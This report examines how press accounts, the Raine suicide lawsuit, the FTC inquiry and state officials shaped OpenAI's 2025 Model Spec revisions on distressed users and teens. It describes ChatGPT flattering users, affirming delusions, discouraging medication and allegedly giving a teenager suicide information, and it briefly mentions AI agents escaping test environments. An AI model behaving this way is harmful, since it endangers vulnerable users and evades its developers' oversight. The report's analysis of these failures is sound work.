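# External pressures behind OpenAI's late-2025 Model Spec changes on vulnerable users

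## The Model Spec and the reports of "AI psychosis" before August 2025

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, sets out how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. In the autumn of 2025, the company rewrote the parts on users in mental distress, users who come to depend on the chatbot, and teenagers. By then, the press had reported on users whose delusions grew during long conversations with ChatGPT, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry. How far this outside pressure explains the new wording depends partly on the old wording and on what OpenAI already knew by the summer of 2025.

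### A statement of intended behaviour

*Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) announced the first draft, which contained broad objectives (help the user, benefit humanity), firm rules, and default behaviours that a user or developer could change. OpenAI meant the text mainly as a guide for researchers and for the people who produce data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A new sentence in the Model Spec therefore does not change ChatGPT until OpenAI trains or otherwise engineers the behaviour into the model.

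OpenAI acknowledged this gap. The first draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), noted that the company had not yet used the document in that form. The version published nine months later, on 12 February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), stated that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the text. A harmful answer from ChatGPT could therefore mean that OpenAI specified the wrong behavior, which would be a reason to rewrite the document, or that the model did not behave as specified, which would not.

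The February 2025 version also gave every instruction a level of authority, which determined who could override it. Platform-level rules ranked highest, and neither developers (businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models) nor users could override them. Developer instructions came next, then user instructions. OpenAI also assigned some of its own defaults to these lower levels, so a user-level default applied only until a developer or user explicitly asked for something else. Context alone could override guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction. For example, a request to talk like a pirate was enough to override the guideline against swearing. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced the platform level with two levels, "root" and "system", and no system message, developer or user can now override a root-level rule.

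### The early wording on distressed users

In May 2024 OpenAI included one sentence on self-harm in the Model Spec's firm rules: the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". A short passage among the defaults covered conversations about mental health. The assistant was to give users a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and supply suicide and crisis resources, ideally local ones. It was not to "change or quit the conversation" or pretend to know what the user was going through.

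The examples beside that passage explain the last instruction. For a user who discloses suicidal thoughts, OpenAI marked three replies as wrong: a brisk referral to a therapist, a cheerful reminder of the good things in life, and a reply in which the model says it is uncomfortable and suggests changing the subject. OpenAI was worried that the model would brush people off, but the plaintiffs in the Raine lawsuit later read the same words as an instruction to keep a suicidal user talking.

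The February 2025 version kept both parts and made them longer. The self-harm ban became a platform-level rule that also required the model to urge immediate help when the user is in imminent danger. The mental health passage became its own section at user level, so a developer or user could in principle override it. Its "should not" became "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI also told the model to avoid giving unrealistic reassurances, normalising harmful behaviour, making diagnoses, and recommending specific treatments or medication.

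Neither passage mentions delusions, mania or dependence on the chatbot. Their worked examples concern an eating disorder and suicidal thoughts, and in both the user is plainly suffering and says so. A man who believes he has discovered a formula that will change the world is instead excited and wants help with it.

The closest guidance in the 2024 Model Spec was in another section, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which gave the example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to state the scientific consensus first and then, if the user persisted, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Although reasonable in that argument, this reply is a poor way to answer someone who is losing touch with reality. In its announcement, OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular, because the principle raised the question of when a model reinforces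 misinformation.

By February 2025 the *Model Spec* had a user-level rule against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Under this rule, the model was to behave like a "firm sounding board" and not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". A model that followed the rule would have declined to endorse many delusions, although OpenAI did not add a rule specifically about delusions until the October 2025 version.

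### The April 2025 update

Two months after writing that rule, OpenAI broke it with an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model it had launched in May 2024. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

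OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, reward signals score each answer the model produces, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it overruled the testers. In the same post, it conceded that sycophancy could raise concerns about "mental health, emotional over-reliance, or risky behavior".

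OpenAI had therefore connected flattery with mental health in writing six weeks before the best-known press investigation appeared, and it may have known of individual cases even earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that in March chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this "got it on our radar".

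The two reporters also found that the withdrawal only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic applied to GG too. The company kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore continued to use a model that OpenAI considered too flattering, though less so than the one it had withdrawn.

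### The press investigations

The first widely read report came on 4 May 2025, when Rolling Stone published Klee (2025), *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, which relied mostly on the testimony of relatives. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), a teacher described how her partner of seven years fell under ChatGPT's spell in four or five weeks. He first used it to organise his day, and later wept over messages that called him a "spiral starchild". An account like this establishes that a family saw a change during a period of heavy chatbot use, but not what the partner's state of mind was beforehand or what he typed.

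*They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (New York Times, 13 June 2025) described Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had asked ChatGPT in May about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Over about a week, in a transcript of more than 2,000 pages, the chatbot told him that he was one of a few souls sent to wake others. It advised him to give up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with people. When Torres reported seeing a message that urged him to get mental help, ChatGPT explained it away as part of the plot. The article also described Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, who came to believe that OpenAI had killed an AI entity he loved. He later died in a confrontation with police.

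What the chatbot wrote to Torres is well documented, but a transcript can't show how he would have fared without it, so the claim that it caused his delusions is an inference. The blogger John Gruber attacked that inference the same day. He granted that the answers fed Torres's paranoia but saw "zero evidence presented that ChatGPT caused them" (Gruber, 2025). Torres had raised the simulation idea himself, and Gruber doubted that a man already taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine was in settled health. But Torres, who had just been through a difficult breakup, and his mother both said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

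In February 2025, OpenAI had already instructed its models in the Model Spec not to recommend specific treatments or medication in conversations about mental health. If ChatGPT had followed that instruction, it would not have given Torres advice about medication when he was visibly distressed, and no new wording would have been needed to prevent it. The Model Spec also had nothing on delusions, so the Torres case involved missing guidance as well as a failure to follow existing guidance.

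The Times article included one piece of evidence that did not depend on users' accounts. Vie McCoy of the research firm Morpheus Systems gave 38 AI models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as claims to be a divine being or to talk with spirits. GPT-4o affirmed the claims 68 percent of the time. The article also noted that the experiences it reported began before the April update and continued after it, which fits the later finding about GG.

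The press reported a third case in August. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness, according to the Times analysis reprinted in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the conversation ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed it using OpenAI's own measures of behaviour that mental health experts say worsens delusions. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) summarised his finding that more than 80 percent of ChatGPT's messages should have been flagged for overvalidation, unwavering agreement or affirming Brooks's uniqueness. This is strong evidence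 of how the chatbot behaved, but it comes from a single conversation that became public because it went badly.

The larger collections are selected in the same way. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project had collected almost 300 such accounts by early 2026. Neither number gives a rate, because nobody knows how many similar crises went unreported or how many would have happened anyway among ChatGPT's users, who numbered 800 million a week by November 2025.

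### How agreement could strengthen a false belief

Most explanations of these cases combine sycophancy with long conversations. A user suggests an unusual idea, and the model, which training has pushed towards answers people like, praises it and elaborates on it. The user takes the praise as a second opinion, grows more confident and writes the next message in stronger terms. The model's next reply is based on the conversation so far, including that message, so it becomes stronger too. Todd Essig, a psychologist who looked at some of Torres's exchanges for the Times, suggested that users may not realise when a chatbot has started role-playing. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats may also contribute, and OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

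Endorsements from a chatbot that endorses everything are no evidence that an idea is right, but they can persuade a user who treats them as evidence. Suppose Brooks had started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that his formula was right, and had assumed that ChatGPT was twice as likely to endorse a true idea as a false one. If he treated each endorsement as independent, each would double the odds. After ten, the odds would be 1,024 to 1,000, and he would think the formula was more likely right than wrong. But if the chatbot would have endorsed a worthless formula just as often, the odds should still be 1 to 1,000.

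*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that careful reasoning may not protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. It presents a formal model in which the simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and in which the researchers can vary how sycophantic the chatbot is. Sycophancy can drive even this user into a false belief. The result shows that the mechanism is coherent and that a victim need not be foolish, but it does not show that the mechanism caused any actual patient's illness.

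A model may fail to pull back because it does not recognise that a conversation has become absurd. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's rival chatbot Claude, told the Times that this can be hard for chatbots in long conversations, according to Longreads (2025). Chat records are consistent with prolonged involvement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 users and some 391,000 messages. Pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel appeared in nine of the users' logs, and so did talk of AI sentience. The paper also found sycophancy and delusional content with GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, but had too little data to compare the two models.

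### The clinical evidence

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It conflates the claim that chatbots make healthy people ill with the claim that they make ill people worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, treats the term as purely descriptive and concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

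In August 2023, before the headlines about "AI psychosis", the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people already prone to psychosis. He reasoned that chatting with one feels like talking to a person, and that few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. He made no claim about people without such a tendency.

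His group at Aarhus University later screened the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of AI chatbots. They found 181 notes that mentioned them, and judged that chatbot use appeared to have worsened the symptoms of dozens of patients, as Futurism reported in early 2026. The main finding was worsened delusions. The team also saw possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's announcement, *New research*, in which Østergaard said that the results supported his hypothesis.

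Clinicians wrote these notes for treatment and had no particular reason to ask about chatbots, so the count probably misses many patients. A note that records heavy chatbot use alongside worsening delusions also does not show which came first. For example, a person entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a lot and is full of plans, and may use a chatbot heavily because it is available when other people are asleep. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has the same limitation. It found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which could be because heavy use harmed people or because troubled people used it heavily.

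Clinicians who have treated such patients tend to describe a loop in which the chatbot affirms the patient's delusions. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 patients in hospital and three outside it by December 2025. He said in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but accepts it as truth and reflects it back. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s. Although drug use was the known cause of his mania, the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

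The evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions is therefore suggestive, and the evidence that they create delusions in healthy people is weak. This difference matters less for the wording of the Model Spec than it does in a courtroom or a clinic, because OpenAI had to decide how its model should respond to a user who was ill, whatever the cause. In the spring of 2025, the Model Spec contained no specific guidance on this.

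### OpenAI's post of 4 August 2025

OpenAI responded to the reports in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It conceded that there had been instances, which it called rare, in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Frank Landymore noted in Futurism that the company had been sending reporters the same prepared statement for more than a month. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged harming vulnerable users, but in the post OpenAI admitted only that the model had missed signs. It did not address whether the model's answers had made anyone worse.

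OpenAI's remedies were changes to the product and to training. Starting that day, ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. It would soon respond to high-stakes personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner, by helping the user think through the decision without giving an answer. OpenAI was also building tools to detect distress, had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to grade long conversations, and was assembling an advisory group on mental health and youth development. It announced all this before the Raine family sued later in August and before the FTC opened its inquiry, so neither event can explain these measures. The post did not mention the Model Spec, which still had no rule on delusions or emotional dependency.

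## The Raine lawsuit and its case against the Model Spec

On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's post of 4 August, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Raine, a California student, had died by suicide that April at the age of 16. The *Complaint* (2025) by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, named three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and up to 20 unidentified employees and investors as defendants.

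Four of the seven causes of action concern ChatGPT as a product. The parents argue that its design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. They bring each claim under both strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does. In a fifth claim, they accuse OpenAI of unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim for the parents' own losses and a survival action for claims that Adam could have brought had he lived.

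The parents asked for damages, including punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's subscription. They also sought a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent for minors, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, refuse questions about suicide methods, end conversations automatically when such methods come up, and submit to quarterly audits.

According to the parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his anxiety by late autumn. They allege that its replies drew him away from his family. One reply said that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen all of him. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family notice his plans, and treated his suicidal thoughts as reasonable. OpenAI's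 automated moderation tool flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, according to Edelson PC, but no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

### OpenAI's post of the same day

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the filing, without naming the Raines. The company conceded that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers, the automated filters that block unsafe answers, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

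This describes a failure to follow instructions and implies no fault in the instructions themselves. OpenAI did not mention the Model Spec.

OpenAI said it had planned to write after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now. Outside events therefore explain the timing of this statement better than the work it described, because the areas it listed (emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy) overlapped heavily with those in its post of 4 August.

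In one example that the existing Model Spec did not cover, OpenAI imagined a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it, so OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality.

### The amended complaint

In August, Edelson PC described the Model Spec as rules "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". The firm's *First Amended Complaint*, signed on 22 October 2025, dropped those words and argued at length that the Model Spec was part of the defect.

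The change makes sense under California law, where a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Showing that a safer design was feasible helps plaintiffs on the second test. The August complaint argued that because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted works, it could have refused Adam too. This comparison supports refusing a request better than it supports ending a conversation. In one refusal that the firm quotes, over an image of a public figure, ChatGPT goes on to offer other help. By October the lawyers had a stronger example of a safer design, a refusal rule that they say OpenAI had used and then abandoned.

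OpenAI published its next version of the Model Spec later that month, so this longer argument probably came too late to influence it. If the lawsuit prompted the October wording, the more likely cause is the August complaint, which covered the Model Spec in only a few paragraphs.

### What the 2022 guidelines required

The lawyers' history begins with guidelines from July 2022, which required ChatGPT to refuse requests for "inappropriate content", which included self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Edelson PC concludes that until May 2024 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. TIME described the guidelines similarly.

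The text is narrower than that, covering only requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that he feels suicidal is not requesting content, although one who asks about methods comes much closer. Under the guidelines, "you" should also take on the task while "the Assistant" refuses, which suggests that OpenAI wrote them for the people who composed training examples. They were not code that shut a conversation down.

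OpenAI's account also conflicts with the lawyers' dates. In its August post, OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and "shift into supportive, empathic language". If so, ChatGPT had stopped giving distressed users a flat refusal a year or more before the first Model Spec. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing its record this way, but transcripts from 2023 could confirm or refute the claim.

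OpenAI did loosen one part of its self-harm rules. The 2022 list included content that merely depicts self-harm, which the Model Spec's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm does not clearly cover. But "enable" covers practical help more directly than the 2022 wording did.

### The instruction to stay in the conversation

OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. It instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. Edelson PC argues that this instruction conflicted with the ban on encouraging self-harm and gave ChatGPT an "unresolvable contradiction". Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

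The wording the lawsuit cites is in the Model Spec, but the evidence of motive is thin. The lawyers rely mainly on how close the document's date was to the launch. They also allege that internal data later showed a sharp rise in mental health crises, but they plead this "on information and belief", meaning they believe it without direct knowledge. OpenAI's examples beside the instruction suggest a different motive, a fear that the model would dismiss suicidal people.

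The lawyers' claim that the document "reprogrammed" ChatGPT is also doubtful, since OpenAI was not yet using the draft in that form. The draft may still have reflected instructions that OpenAI was already using internally, and the family's lawyers could look for those in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

The two instructions are compatible in principle, since crisis-line counsellors generally keep a caller talking without encouraging suicide. Whether a chatbot should attempt this is a harder question.

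The argument for stopping the conversation is that a chatbot cannot give a suicidal user the help a person can. According to Edelson PC, a group of clinicians published an open letter on 17 September 2025 recommending that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and by directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A counsellor can call for help, but in August 2025 OpenAI sent only threats against other people to human reviewers and, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A long conversation can also take the place of human contact. And if safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, keeping a suicidal user talking makes the model less reliable.

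The case against stopping is that admitting to suicidal thoughts is hard, and a person who has just done so may take a refusal as rejection and not try anyone else. The clinicians' message included a number to call, unlike the 2022 refusal that the lawyers want back, "I can't answer that". This makes the message closer to the crisis referrals in the Model Spec than to that refusal. However, an open letter is expert opinion and cannot show which approach saves more lives.

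A model can also refuse to discuss suicide methods while continuing to talk with the user, which is roughly what OpenAI's two instructions together required. Most of the worst replies alleged in the Raine case would have violated either policy.

### The February 2025 revision

Edelson PC alleges that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content" and put it in a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations", which required the model only to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The firm adds that copyrighted material still triggered automatic refusal.

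The headings are real, and the second does sound weaker. But the lawyers reproduce only the February list of disallowed content, which omits self-harm, and no earlier list under that heading that included it. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm also stayed among the strictest rules. The lawyers acknowledge this but argue that OpenAI knew the ban did not work, which is a criticism of how ChatGPT behaved in practice. The new heading could have mattered if it led the people grading the model's answers to be more lenient, but showing this would take evidence from inside OpenAI.

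The lawyers also argue that the February text contains a three-step script of acknowledging the user's feelings, reassuring them and keeping the conversation going. They say ChatGPT followed it when it told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. But the same passage of the Model Spec warned against "normalizing harmful behavior", and the platform-level rule forbade encouraging self-harm. A model that followed the whole text would not have written that reply. In another exchange they cite, ChatGPT urged Adam to talk before he did anything final. A counsellor might have urged the same, but would not have validated his despair first, as ChatGPT allegedly did.

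As evidence of an effect, the firm cites the rise in Adam's daily use from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. But the rise may have begun before 12 February, and dependence could have grown without any new instruction. OpenAI also wrote in the February version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The lawyers are also inconsistent about when the refusal rule ended, dating it to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

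### "Assume best intentions"

In both complaints, Edelson PC argues that the Model Spec required the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions," and forbade it to ask users what they meant, so it could not identify which requests were about suicide. This argument is in tension with the newer claim that the Model Spec had abolished refusal, though plaintiffs may plead alternative theories.

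The lawyers blame this conflict on the rushed launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI's announcement that month listed "assume best intentions" among the defaults, followed by asking clarifying questions when necessary. The defaults ranked below the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. The presumption of good intent might still have made the model slower to detect the intent of a user who presented his questions as curiosity. But it cannot explain replies to a user whose intent was plain, and the lawyers themselves allege that in the final conversation ChatGPT acknowledged it understood what Adam was asking.

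### GPT-4o's test results

The strongest numbers in the case come from the system card for GPT-5, the safety report that OpenAI published with that model on 7 August 2025. Both complaints cite it. GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the self-harm instructions category when testers gave it a single harmful prompt, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several rounds of messages. Edelson PC infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had built the model for long conversations.

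The 26.5-point drop shows that GPT-4o's perfect score on single prompts was a poor guide to how it behaved in longer exchanges, which matches what OpenAI conceded on 26 August. The drop measures the effect of conversation length alone only if the two tests were otherwise equally hard, and it does not mean that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm.

These figures support the family's claim that OpenAI tested the product badly more than the family's claim about the Model Spec. A model that fails the test is breaking the ban on enabling self-harm, and clearer wording might not have made it comply. The family's lawyers seem aware of this difficulty. In October, Edelson PC cited OpenAI's statement about long conversations as an admission, but also called it "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. The firm says that ChatGPT often gave Adam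 no warning, even in a first exchange.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint in court on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI's lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

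IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reported that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT and cited its user agreement. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reported that the company invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. Whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates is disputed.

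The 100 referrals are compatible with much of what the family alleges. Edelson PC had already written that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources while it continued to discuss methods. The rest of those replies matters more than the count, but the public cannot check it because OpenAI filed under seal the chats that it says give "more context". The boy's earlier suicidal thoughts bear more on whether ChatGPT caused his death than on how it should have answered when he disclosed them.

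Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the family's main facts, including that it "twice changed its Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in self-harm discussions", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. That claim overstates what either version of the Model Spec required.

### The litigation by late 2026

Fortune (2025) reported that two legal organisations filed seven more suits in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. One plaintiff was Allan Brooks, the recruiter who had come to believe that his formula would change the world.

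On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases, including *Raine*, in a single California proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

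A related but separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Seeborg refused to pause it in favour of the state cases. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Like the coordination order, this ruling is procedural and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

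State governments have also sued OpenAI, on a different legal theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it had presented unsafe products as safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

By 1 December 2026, the California proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in the proceeding that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. If it wins that point, the families will depend more on proving negligence, and successive versions of the Model Spec could matter more as evidence of what OpenAI considered and decided.

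One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts that March, ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and rewritten the Model Spec's guidance on distressed users and teenagers. If the allegations are true, these changes did not prevent the kind of failure the Raines described.

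## The FTC inquiry, parental controls and age prediction from September 2025

On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued OpenAI, the FTC announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and what they did to limit it. OpenAI had promised parental controls nine days earlier, so the inquiry cannot have prompted that promise, but it could have influenced what OpenAI did afterwards.

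### The FTC's orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents and written answers from a company even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from delivery to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers. In a covering letter dated 10 September, the FTC (2025) offered to discuss the timing by telephone. A company that received its order on 11 September and got no extension had until 26 October.

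The FTC said it was studying "AI companions", but defined the term to include any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. That definition covers ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general assistant.

Many of the questions concerned minors. The FTC wanted monthly figures on time spent chatting and revenue for each age group of users. It asked for complaints about harm to minors, concerns raised by the company's employees, and every method of checking ages that the company had considered, with its reasons for any it rejected. It also demanded all rules and guidelines, from any period, on what the chatbots produce, which would seem to include every version of the Model Spec.

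Most of the FTC's questions covered the period up to the day a company finished complying, so OpenAI could report safeguards it introduced while preparing its answers, which gave it a reason to act quickly. But the FTC did not order any company to change its product, and OpenAI's answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inquiry affected its decisions.

The FTC described the inquiry as a study without "a specific law enforcement purpose", and all three commissioners approved it. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* relies on media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking the risks to children. It does not name the companies. One commissioner, Mark Meador, cited Adam Raine's death in a separate statement, according to The Washington Times (2025), and contrasted chatbots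 with familiar internet platforms that offer parental controls. The press reports and the lawsuit therefore helped to produce the inquiry, so it is hard to treat the three as separate causes of OpenAI's actions.

The FTC set no timetable for the study (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It began an earlier 6(b) study, on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later (FTC, 2025). It does not appear to have published one on companion chatbots by early December 2026, almost 15 months after it issued the orders.

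In the summer of 2026, too late to influence the 2025 Model Spec revisions, the FTC opened a separate inquiry into possible consumer protection violations by OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before possible litigation. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed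 the subpoenas the next day.

### The attorneys general, the Senate and SB 243

Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, probably had more leverage over OpenAI in September 2025 than any other officials. They oversee the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and the company wanted to restructure its business without a legal challenge from either. On 5 September they wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They said the company's safeguards had not worked and asked what it was doing about safety. On 28 October they let the restructuring go ahead, with conditions on safety.

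OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) names both attorneys general among the policymakers who helped to "inform our approach". This is OpenAI's clearest statement linking public officials to one of its new safeguards, although the company did not say what it changed on their advice. OpenAI had promised the controls three days before their letter, so the attorneys general may have influenced the details of the controls more than the decision to introduce them.

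On 16 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the harms of AI chatbots. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified that a homework helper had become his son's confidant and then a "suicide coach". OpenAI published its plans for age prediction the same day. The hearing may well have determined the timing, but OpenAI was probably already developing a system to estimate the ages of hundreds of millions of people.

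California's legislature was also considering SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. OpenAI had already started suggesting breaks to all users on 4 August, before the bill became law.

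### The 120-day plan and conversation routing

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days, through the end of the year. OpenAI wrote that the work had "already been underway" and that it had begun building tools for families earlier in 2025. Its 4 August post supports part of this, since it mentioned the physicians and the expert advisory group a month earlier. But that post did not mention parental controls, so OpenAI's own statement is the only public evidence that work on them began before the lawsuit.

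Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, dismissed the plan as vague promises. He said Altman should either state that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw it.

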